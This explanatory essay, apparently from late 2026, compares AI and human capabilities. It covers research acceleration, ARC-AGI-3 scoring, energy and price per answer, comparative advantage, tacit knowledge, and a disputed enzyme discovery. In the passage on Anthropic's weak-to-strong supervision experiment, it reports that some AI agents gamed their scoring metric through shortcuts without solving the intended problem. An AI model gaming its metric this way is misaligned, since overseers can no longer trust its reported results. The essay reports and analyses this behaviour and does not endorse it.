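METR tried to measure AI's effect on research by examining internal data at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and published its assessment on 5 November. According to the findings Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR attributes most of the present acceleration to the use of AI in research.

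The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR, which also relied on staff surveys and about 15 interviews, is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration but do not settle how much AI contributed.

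Even if research has become twice as fast, machines need not have taken over the judgement. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up the work mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Suppose that human judgement takes up a fraction j of a project and AI makes everything else k times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

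1 / (j + (1 − j)/k).

If judgement takes three eighths of research time and AI does the rest five times as fast, research goes twice as fast overall. Faster agents could then raise the speedup to at most about 2.7 times, unless they also took over some of the judgement. METR expected no significant bottleneck from algorithms, computation or data in the next 12 months. But it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident in its final assessment.

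uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's summary, gives further reasons for caution. The index concentrates on verifiable tasks, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison. On the other hand, METR may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates have risen again recently.

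Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say that they depended on the removed material. Even people who saw that material could interpret much of it in several ways. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement, even though checking the evidence would be especially valuable on this question.

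### Soft tasks with a measurable outcome

Machines already do well at some tasks that seem to depend on judgement. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, June 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An experimenter can measure persuasion within minutes by asking for someone's opinion before and after a conversation or by counting the money raised. A developer can use the same measurement as a reward in training.

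Forecasting is another such task. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, its running comparison of people and models. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute's straight-line projection had models catching up in late 2026. GPT-4.5 is old by now, so the result says little about how current models would do. Questions about the future are slow to resolve, but developers can train on ones that have already been resolved, provided the model has not read the answers.

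In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Several copies of Claude looked for ways in which a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap in performance that a method recovered:

(result − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score).

Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, and the agents reached 97% after five more days of work. But the score only partly measured what the researchers wanted. Some agents found shortcuts that raised it without solving the intended problem, and the best method did not significantly improve one of Anthropic's production models.

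In all of these cases, someone had found a way to score answers to a question of judgement numerically. Machines therefore seem to lag mainly because good measures are missing, and less because the subject is subtle. If so, the lag will shrink wherever people find a better measure. Designing measures also requires judgement, and METR's ratings suggest that models have improved at it within a year. A model that could design sound evaluations would help developers train judgement in other areas. A faulty evaluation would undermine that training, because the model being trained would learn to exploit its flaws.

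The speed of experiments will probably matter too. An agent can often do a first test of a machine-learning idea on a small model within hours, so it could try thousands of ideas and learn which kinds succeed, although results on small models do not always hold for large ones. An epidemiologist who has to follow patients for ten years gets one result in that time, and so does a machine, unless it finds a quicker measurement that predicts the outcome. Machine judgement should therefore catch up earlier in machine learning than in epidemiology. In philosophy, experts disagree about how to judge good work, so even a test that showed a machine ahead might not convince them.

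## How much experience, energy and money an answer takes

An epidemiologist who sees one result in ten years has to learn a great deal from it. This ability is called sample efficiency, and it refers to how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. It is separate from how much energy or money each answer takes once the learning is over. A learner can need an enormous amount of experience and still use very little energy or money per answer afterwards.

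Suppose a specialist's education costs $200,000, and she gives 100,000 answers over her career at $20 each. Including her education, each answer costs $22. Suppose also that a model costs $100 million to train and 5 cents per answer. Its average cost falls to hers only after about 4.6 million answers, but after a billion it is 15 cents. The model's need for more examples than a person therefore matters little when millions of people want the same skill and there is plenty of data to learn it from, but it matters much more for a rare disease with 200 recorded cases.

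### Words heard and words read

Experience of language is convenient to compare because words are easy to count. Recordings in American homes suggest that a child hears between 2 and 7 million words a year, or at most about 90 million by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or 300,000 times the most a 13-year-old is likely to have heard.

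The ratio exaggerates the gap, because Qwen3 learned more than a hundred languages, several sciences and computer programming from those words, which no child does. A fairer test fixes the number of words and measures what a model can learn from them. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits language models to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a stricter track. Much of the text is transcribed speech and simple writing.

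*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2023) reports that the winning entries scored higher on the competition's tests, which mostly cover grammar and basic language understanding, than models trained on trillions of words. The winners used a better network design. Many other teams ordered the training material from easy to hard to imitate childhood, but this rarely helped.

These models still didn't learn the way children do. In the 2024 round, scores rose strongly with the amount of computation a team used, and no entry beat the organisers' baseline models in the track that combined text with images. Teams could also train on the same text many times, until the organisers set a limit of ten passes in 2025. Even so, 100 million words seem to be enough for a machine to learn most of English grammar, though they are not enough for the mathematics and programming that large models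 can do. Nobody learns those from the conversation a child hears either.

### What counts as prior learning

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), by Brenden Lake and colleagues, makes the best-known argument that people learn from far less experience than machines do. It describes a DeepMind program that practised the video game Frostbite for the equivalent of 924 hours and still scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for two hours. By 2021, a program called EfficientZero could beat the human reference score on the median Atari game after only two hours of play per game, although Frostbite was still one of the games it played badly.

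Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, said in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that language models generalise dramatically worse than people do. One of his examples was a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours.

The teenager, though, has been seeing and moving for 16 years, with a brain that evolution shaped for both. Sutskever accepts this as an explanation for skills that depend on sight and movement. But he points out that people also learn mathematics and programming from little practice, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people probably have a better method of learning than machines do. The argument is good but not decisive, because abilities that evolved for one purpose may be useful for another.

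Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, explain how people could learn so fast. People expect objects to come in types with similar causal properties, so someone who knows what happens to a dropped cup can predict what happens to a dropped bowl. They also expect most events to have only one or a few causes. Both assumptions usually hold in everyday life, especially among tools and buildings that people designed for other people. On this account, fast human learning depends on the environment fitting these assumptions, and people would lose much of their advantage in one that didn't.

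People can also choose their experience, which is a reason not to measure it only by quantity. Lange and Kording mention students who spend the least time on their problem sets and get the highest grades. This may be because able students finish quickly. A million more records of the same kind would not rule out that explanation, but asking some students to spend longer might. A learner that can intervene may need only a handful of trials to answer a question that no amount of observation would settle.

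Evolution and pretraining both supply learning before a task begins, but evolution can pass on far less information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes for the whole body, while a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes. The genome is too small to carry a library's worth of knowledge, but it can carry a way of learning that evolved over an immense number of lives.

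A fair comparison has to start counting at the same point for the human and the machine. It can start from nothing, with a newborn and a network of random weights, or from the first contact with a new task, with an educated adult and a trained model. The Frostbite comparison mixed the two by comparing an adult player with a program that began with random weights. Counting from first contact leaves out most of what the machine consumed, but it is useful for judging how fast each will learn something new.

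### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring rule

The best test of learning from first contact is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 unfamiliar video games published in March 2026. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation hired developers to invent the games, and its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the design. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The games avoid words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge of the world helps little. Early levels teach the basic mechanics, and later levels combine them.

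The score depends on how many actions a player takes, compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. Thinking is free, and only moves in the game count. For each level ℓ that the machine completes, the score is

S_ℓ = (h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions the machine took and h is the median number among the people who completed that level. A level the machine doesn't complete scores zero. The score for a game weights each level by its number:

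game score = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n).

The rule also caps the credit a machine gets for beating people, and this cap affects only high scores. The final result is the average over all games. Suppose a machine plays a five-level game as follows.

| Level | Human actions | Machine actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
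| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 4.03 and the weights to 15, so the score is 27%. A machine can complete four levels out of five and still get a low score. If it needed ten times as many actions as people on a level, it would get only 1% for that level, so trying everything at random leads to a low score.

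ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, across the 25 public games. All ten players finished one game, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Human performance is therefore less impressive than the foundation's slogan that people can solve 100% of the games. The slogan means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it.

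momom2, a commentator on an online forum, objects that the baseline comes only from people who succeeded, and that the rule then treats their median as 100%. The objection is right about the scale. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A machine with 60% would therefore be well ahead of the average member of the public who walked into the testing centre, and still behind someone who finishes every level at a typical pace.

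### From under 1% to 99.9% in six months

Machines at first scored far below either standard. These are some of their scores on the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation keeps off the internet but uses to test companies' models.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | standard | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | spring | standard | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July | standard | 7.8% |
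| Claude Opus 5 | July | standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | provider's | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one of the runs with the provider's harness, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The foundation had expected people to stay more efficient, because it thought a machine that could solve a game would still need to explore more. But it found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

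Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, using a few symbols each to record the lengths of moving parts, the coordinates of controls and the order of planned moves. With notes like these, the model does not have to reconstruct the state of the game from the picture at every turn.

The result is strong evidence against the claim that machines always need more experience than people to learn something new. It doesn't show how they would compare if training counted as experience. Astra may also have practised on similar games. The format became public in March, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 on similar puzzles without seeing the hidden ones. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. It did very well on a puzzle with common mechanics but worse than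 its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

That pattern would fit a model that had practised this kind of game, though nobody outside Anthropic knows what was in the training data. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out two months later. But the hidden games use many mechanics that the public ones lack, so even a model that had practised would have had a lot to work out. All the games are closed systems with fixed rules and a definite goal, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that success at them amounts to human-level general intelligence.

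### Failures of learning and failures of memory

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded runs to look for causes of the low scores of spring 2026. The foundation's staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' written reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but not its purpose. In one game, Opus 4.7 had worked out by its sixth move that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but it never inferred that it should aim the container and dip it to copy the picture in the corner.

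Models also mistook the new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combinations of keys for Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and wasted moves playing it that way. Prior learning was a handicap here, because a player who had never heard of Breakout could not have made this mistake.

Models sometimes completed a level despite misinterpreting the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions using the false theory that a click teleported its character. The game was about matching shapes and pushing them. The first level was easy enough to finish with this theory, so the model kept using it in the second level and never recovered.

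OpenAI found a different cause for some of this behaviour. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part as well. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the oldest part instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize later measured a similar effect with Astra.

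Memory loss could explain why GPT-5.5 recognised a mirror effect in one game and then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger and Pong. A person who forgot their reasoning after each move might do the same. Memory loss explains Opus 4.7's errors less well, because they came from a false belief that lasted too long.

The choice of harness can affect a model's score more than the amount of reasoning does. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at the maximum setting. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW warns against this because the two scores come from different harnesses.

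François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts scores achieved with general features that any customer can use, but not with software built for this particular test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, since every model gets the same treatment. The provider's harness seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute before.

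A later study suggests that the models also had trouble seeing the games. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same opening level, which takes people about ten actions, in four forms. When the model got the grid as 4,096 numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and failed. It needed 12 to 24 actions with a picture, 12 with a picture and a description of the objects, and 6 when it could also write programs. Each form had only one trial, so the exact numbers mean little, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

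*ARC-AGI-3* argued the opposite, that the number format wasn't holding models back. Its evidence was one game on which Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% when researchers added a hand-built harness. But the harness let the model use programs to process its records, which may have made up for poor perception. The two findings are compatible if a model can overcome the format with enough help. Most people would probably also fail a video game presented as a page of numbers, so some of the original gap between people and models may have had little to do with learning.

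### Energy per answer

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the body uses at rest. An hour of thought therefore uses about 20 watt-hours, or a third of a watt-hour per minute.

In August 2025, Google published one of the few energy measurements for a large commercial AI service. The median text request to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds. Someone who takes ten minutes to write a short email uses 3.3 watt-hours in the brain alone, and the laptop may well need more. For routine text, the machine therefore already used less energy.

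*How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham et al., 2025) estimated that OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 used roughly 30 watt-hours on a long reasoning request, enough to run a human brain for an hour and a half. By that estimate, the models used less energy than a brain only if the request would have taken a person longer than that. The estimate relied on response times and assumptions about hardware, and both models are now old. Google reported that its own energy use per request had fallen 33-fold in a year.

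A brain probably still uses far less energy than an AI to play an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize calculates that a human tester's brain used 30 watt-hours in a 90-minute session of about nine games, or 3.3 watt-hours per game, which it prices at 0.067 cents. Astra's 99.9% run cost $342 per game, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the $342 pays for hardware, staff and profit as well as power. Even if only 1% of it went on electricity, though, that $3.42 would buy about 17 kilowatt-hours at the same price, some 5,000 times what the brain used.

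Learning takes energy too. Meta reported 30.84 million processor-hours for training its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024. At 700 watts per processor, that is about 21.6 gigawatt-hours. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, so the training took about as much energy as 6,000 brains use in that time. But copies of a trained model need no further training, so if the copies give 100 billion answers, training adds only about 0.2 watt-hours to each.

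### What people and models charge

Companies sell model output by the token, so the price of an answer depends on how much the model writes. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, according to the programmer Simon Willison. At that rate, a 500-token reply costs 2.5 cents and one with 20,000 tokens of working costs a dollar, plus a little for the input. A model with a lower token price can still cost more per answer if it writes more. In 2025, Nous Research gave several models a school-competition problem for *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*. A version of DeepSeek's R1 used 3,104 reasoning tokens on average and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used 268, and both got the answer right. R1's token price would have had to be about one-twelfth of gpt-oss-120b's for the two to cost the same.

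On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of static puzzles, machines were cheaper than people by the end of 2025. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that GPT-5.2 solved 52.9% of the puzzles at $1.90 per attempt, or about $3.60 per puzzle solved. The human testers received $5 per puzzle, plus at least $115 for turning up.

On ARC-AGI-3, people are still cheaper. The foundation paid them at least $115 per session, or $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished. If people finish 42% of games, as they did in the public set, a finished game costs about $35. Astra's best run cost nearly ten times as much. The hidden games are harder than the public ones, so the human cost is probably higher than $35, but it would have to be far higher to match Astra's.

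More reasoning often made Astra's runs cheaper. In the provider's harness, the cost fell from $23,457 with no reasoning to $17,332 at the maximum setting, presumably because a player who understands a game finishes it in fewer moves.

Research mathematics is at the other extreme. Astra's correct solutions in First Proof cost about $5 each, the price of three minutes of a mathematician's time at $100 an hour. The machine's price advantage is largest where the model has had a lot to learn from, and smallest, or negative, where it has to explore something new, so it doesn't simply shrink as problems get harder.

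Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold. On ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of the three puzzle sets, a score of nearly 90% cost an estimated $4,500 per puzzle in December 2024 and $11.64 a year later. Even if prices fell only ninefold a year, Astra's price for an unfamiliar game would drop below $35 in a little over a year.

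There is already a sign that prices are falling. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the games in the spring, at a cost of about $10,000, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In November, Banwait reported a score of 16.53% from a freely available model that ran for at most nine hours on one graphics processor. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the whole set of games cost at most $18. The two runs aren't directly comparable, because Banwait's system was built for these games and the competition uses a different hidden set. The cost of reaching a given test score can also fall faster than the cost of useful work, because developers tune their models to popular tests.

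Falling prices also don't mean falling bills. Many customers move to the newest model, which costs more, and give it longer tasks.

### Comparative advantage while machine time is scarce

Even if a machine becomes both better and cheaper at everything, people may still have work to do, because who should do a task depends on what each gives up by doing it. The economist David Ricardo showed this for countries that trade in 1817, and the same argument applies to people and machines.

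Suppose a firm needs 16 customer interviews a day and as many data analyses as it can get. It has ten hours of machine time and one employee, who works eight hours.

| | Analyses per hour | Interviews per hour | Analyses given up per interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Employee | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The machine is better than the employee at both interviews and analyses. If it does the interviews, they take four hours, and it produces 120 analyses in the other six. The employee adds 8, for a total of 128. If the employee does the interviews, they fill her whole day, and the machine produces 200 analyses in its ten hours. The firm gets 72 more analyses this way, even though she is the worse interviewer, because the interviews take the place of only 8 of her analyses but would take the place of 80 of the machine's.

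This reasoning guarantees her something useful to do, but not a good wage. If an analysis sells for $5, an hour of machine time is worth $100 and a machine interview costs $25. The employee does two interviews an hour, so the firm would pay her up to $50 an hour. In general,

highest wage = (her output per hour / the machine's output per hour) × price of a machine hour.

If new data centres bring the price of a machine hour down to $10, she can earn at most $5 an hour from interviews. If the price falls to $1, she can earn at most 50 cents an hour, which is too little to live on even though she still has a comparative advantage in interviews.

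Noah Smith, an economics writer, argued in 2024 that this need not happen. He says computing power will always be limited, and if machines become extremely productive, people will find such valuable uses for them that an hour of machine time stays expensive. In the example, analyses would keep their price however many the firm produced. This is possible for a while, but the price of a service usually falls as its supply grows.

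In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models the long-run economy on the assumption that machines can do all economically valuable work. In his model, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of total income approaches zero as computing power grows. A small share of a much larger economy could still be a decent income, particularly if machines make most goods cheap. Land and electricity may not get cheaper, though, because data centres need them too.

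The cap also assumes that a machine can replace the employee. Some customers may insist on talking to a person and be willing to pay more for it. In other jobs, the employee may know things about the firm or its customers that nobody has written down, and cheaper computing doesn't give the machine those facts.

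## Specialised, local and unwritten knowledge

Reasoning only works out what its premises imply or make likely, so more computing power can't supply a missing fact. Someone who knows that a train leaves at noon and takes two hours can infer that it should arrive at two, but they can't work out from this whether the driver has called in sick, however long they think.

The same problem arises in medicine. Suppose a man's blood pressure stays high during a week in hospital, although his doctors have prescribed three drugs and his chart records that he has had every dose. A machine that reads the chart could sensibly suspect a condition that resists these drugs and recommend a scan. But the night nurse has seen him hide the tablets in a tissue. If 30% of patients with charts like his hide their tablets, and the charts don't show which ones, a machine that has only the charts can correctly judge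 whether a patient is taking the tablets in at most 70% of cases, however long it deliberates.

Good reasoning can still help find the missing fact. A careful doctor would think of missed doses and ask the nurse, and a machine could do the same. When a machine gets a case wrong, one way to find out why is to give it the missing fact and let it try again. If it now succeeds, it lacked knowledge, and if it still fails, its reasoning is at fault. The failure is mixed if the machine could have asked the nurse but didn't, because better reasoning would have led it to the fact.

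### Tacit, local and private knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in what they do but have not put into words, or cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that we know more than we can tell. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. Physics gives a formula for how sharply to turn at a given speed and lean, but few cyclists know it, and learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride.

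The sociologist Harry Collins distinguished tacit knowledge that someone could write down from tacit knowledge that nobody can pass on in words. In the 1970s he studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. He found none that had succeeded from published papers alone, and the successful builders had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser. One important detail was the length of an electrical lead, which is easy to write down once someone realises it matters. A machine could acquire this sort of knowledge by interviewing experts or watching them work.

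Bodily skill requires practice as well as instructions. To acquire it, a machine would need a robot body with suitable sensors, and many attempts. Collins thought the hardest kind of unwritten knowledge to acquire was knowledge of a society's changing conventions, such as how cyclists negotiate with drivers in a particular city. He thought only someone who takes part in the society can keep up with them. Language models have learned many conventions from text, which is evidence against a strong version of this claim, but they may still miss the ones that people rarely write about.

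Local knowledge is knowledge of a particular place, organisation or moment that the people there hold and seldom record. The economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* made it famous and argued that no central planner could gather it all. One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty. The fact that a ship has room this week is easy to state, so it isn't tacit, but few people know it and it will soon be out of date. A machine needs a sensor or a person to report such facts as they change.

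Other knowledge is recorded but private, such as a company's code or the draft of a thesis. A machine can read it once the owner grants access. The nurse's observation was local knowledge, and it would have become a private record if she had added it to the chart. If she could tell that a patient was getting worse but couldn't explain how she knew, that would be tacit knowledge.

### Experienced developers on their own code

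Software projects contain all of these kinds of knowledge. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) tested what AI tools add for people who already have such knowledge. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

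The measure was the percentage change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

Before the tasks, the developers predicted that AI would reduce their completion time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts had also predicted a reduction of 38% to 39%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Two of these, the developers' familiarity with their code and the amount of context the code leaves implicit, involve knowledge the tools lacked. But another was the tools' unreliability, which could come from poor reasoning. To separate missing knowledge from poor reasoning, someone would have to write down the context the developers carried in their heads, give it to the tools and repeat the tasks. The trial also compared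 developers with and without AI, so it doesn't show how the tools would have done alone.

A follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. It covered more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these changes in working time:

| Group | Change with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
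| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers' shift from an estimated slowdown to an estimated speedup suggests that the tools now help even people who know their code very well, though the interval still includes a small slowdown. The new developers' projects tended to be smaller and less mature, so they should have gained more if knowledge of a large, old project were all that limited AI's usefulness. Their estimated gain was smaller, but the intervals overlap too much to rule out that they gained more.

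METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because enthusiastic users of AI declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the developers did not submit some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from joining. The true saving is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

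The original trial had a similar problem. One of the participating developers explains in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he didn't submit tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and that he left out large, open-ended ones because they were harder to describe. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the later data and gives speedups from 5% to 25%, depending on the developer and the task. Its assumptions were chosen to favour high values, to see how much the missing tasks could matter.

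### Novices in a biology laboratory

Developers can do all their work in text, but laboratory work also takes physical skill. The best evidence on physical skill is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It followed 153 people with little laboratory experience, who spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus, from handling small volumes of liquid to keeping cells alive. All the participants could use the internet, and 77 of them could also use the leading language models of the time. Nobody showed them how to do the work.

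One study examined whether language models' good scores on written biology tests carry over to laboratory work. The researchers suspected that such tests leave out hands-on skill, which they call somatic tacit knowledge. Four of the 77 people who could use language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who could not (6.6%).

Too few people finished for this to show that the models were useless. Even ten successes against five would not have been statistically significant. On the cell culture task alone, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed significance. People with the models also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

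Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This is only indirect evidence that novices needed to see the work being done. The trial had no group with a human teacher, which would have shown how much an expert's presence adds.

Some failures also did not involve manual skill. In the molecular cloning task, the models had to analyse DNA sequences and recommend materials, and they often got both wrong. Their users asked for materials sooner but, as a result of these errors, got the right ones no more often. The errors look like failures of reasoning or recall, although the models may also have lacked some of the facts. Newer models may avoid them without having any more manual skill.

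### Writing down what protein designers know

Protein design gives a more recent comparison with specialists. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, for example to block a molecule involved in a disease. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes an attempt to put the working knowledge of a design campaign into one long prompt. Claude had to use design software to work out where on a target the binder should attach and which sequence to use, because the prompt did not specify either.

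An outside laboratory then made and tested the proteins. According to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*, 26.7% of one Claude model's designs and 22.6% of another's attached to their targets when the model worked on all 15 targets in one session. The rate rose to 35.1% when the model worked on each target separately. In a typical campaign, 10% to 15% of designs succeed. For most targets from public design contests, Claude's designs succeeded more often than the contestants', and its best design bound more tightly than the winner's.

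The laboratory, Adaptyv Bio, did not know which Claude model had made which design, so it could not favour one model. The comparison with people is weaker because Anthropic ran the study and chose mostly well-studied targets. For four of the six contests, Claude could also have looked up the human entries, although it was instructed not to use them.

Despite these weaknesses, the study shows that much of this expertise was tacit only in Collins's weaker sense, since someone could write it down and a machine could then use it. The laboratory still did the hands-on work of making and testing the proteins.

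### The disputed enzyme discovery

When a machine makes a discovery, it can be hard to tell whose knowledge it used. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. Claude had searched for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20.

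SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco, co vědcům* describes how an agent, during a search, read a stretch of viral DNA as plain text and noticed something its prompt had not mentioned, a short sequence that recurred at regular intervals next to an enzyme. The agent measured the gaps, compared the pattern with known systems and wrote a report. Biologists already knew the enzyme, but Anthropic claimed that the repeats and a partner gene beside the enzyme were new.

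Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group had not published the work, but he had used Claude throughout his research. elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* quotes him as saying that Claude had access to his thesis draft, the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators.

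Mestre says he can't prove that any of this reached the model that made the discovery. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists knew more, and steered the search more, than the company admits. Anthropic denies training Claude on users' conversations and says its biologists have no access to them, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that nobody has established that the company used his work.

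A third possibility is that Claude found the pattern independently. Mestre says his group had identified the system's RNA molecules from the same 2022 experimental data that Claude later found. If anyone could have found that evidence by looking, the group's private knowledge only gave it a head start, which a fast enough searcher could overcome. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded anything. It would also have to publish the full instructions, because someone well informed could still have used them to guide the model to the pattern.

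Even if Claude did find the pattern by itself, it shares the credit with people. Other scientists had collected the data, and Anthropic's biologists chose the question and ran the follow-up experiments. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. He told CNN that agents are very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field".

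When nobody yet knows what a system does, the answer may not be in any existing record, so more searching may not be enough, and someone will have to do experiments. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London doubts that robots will soon be able to do the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

### When a person improves on a better machine

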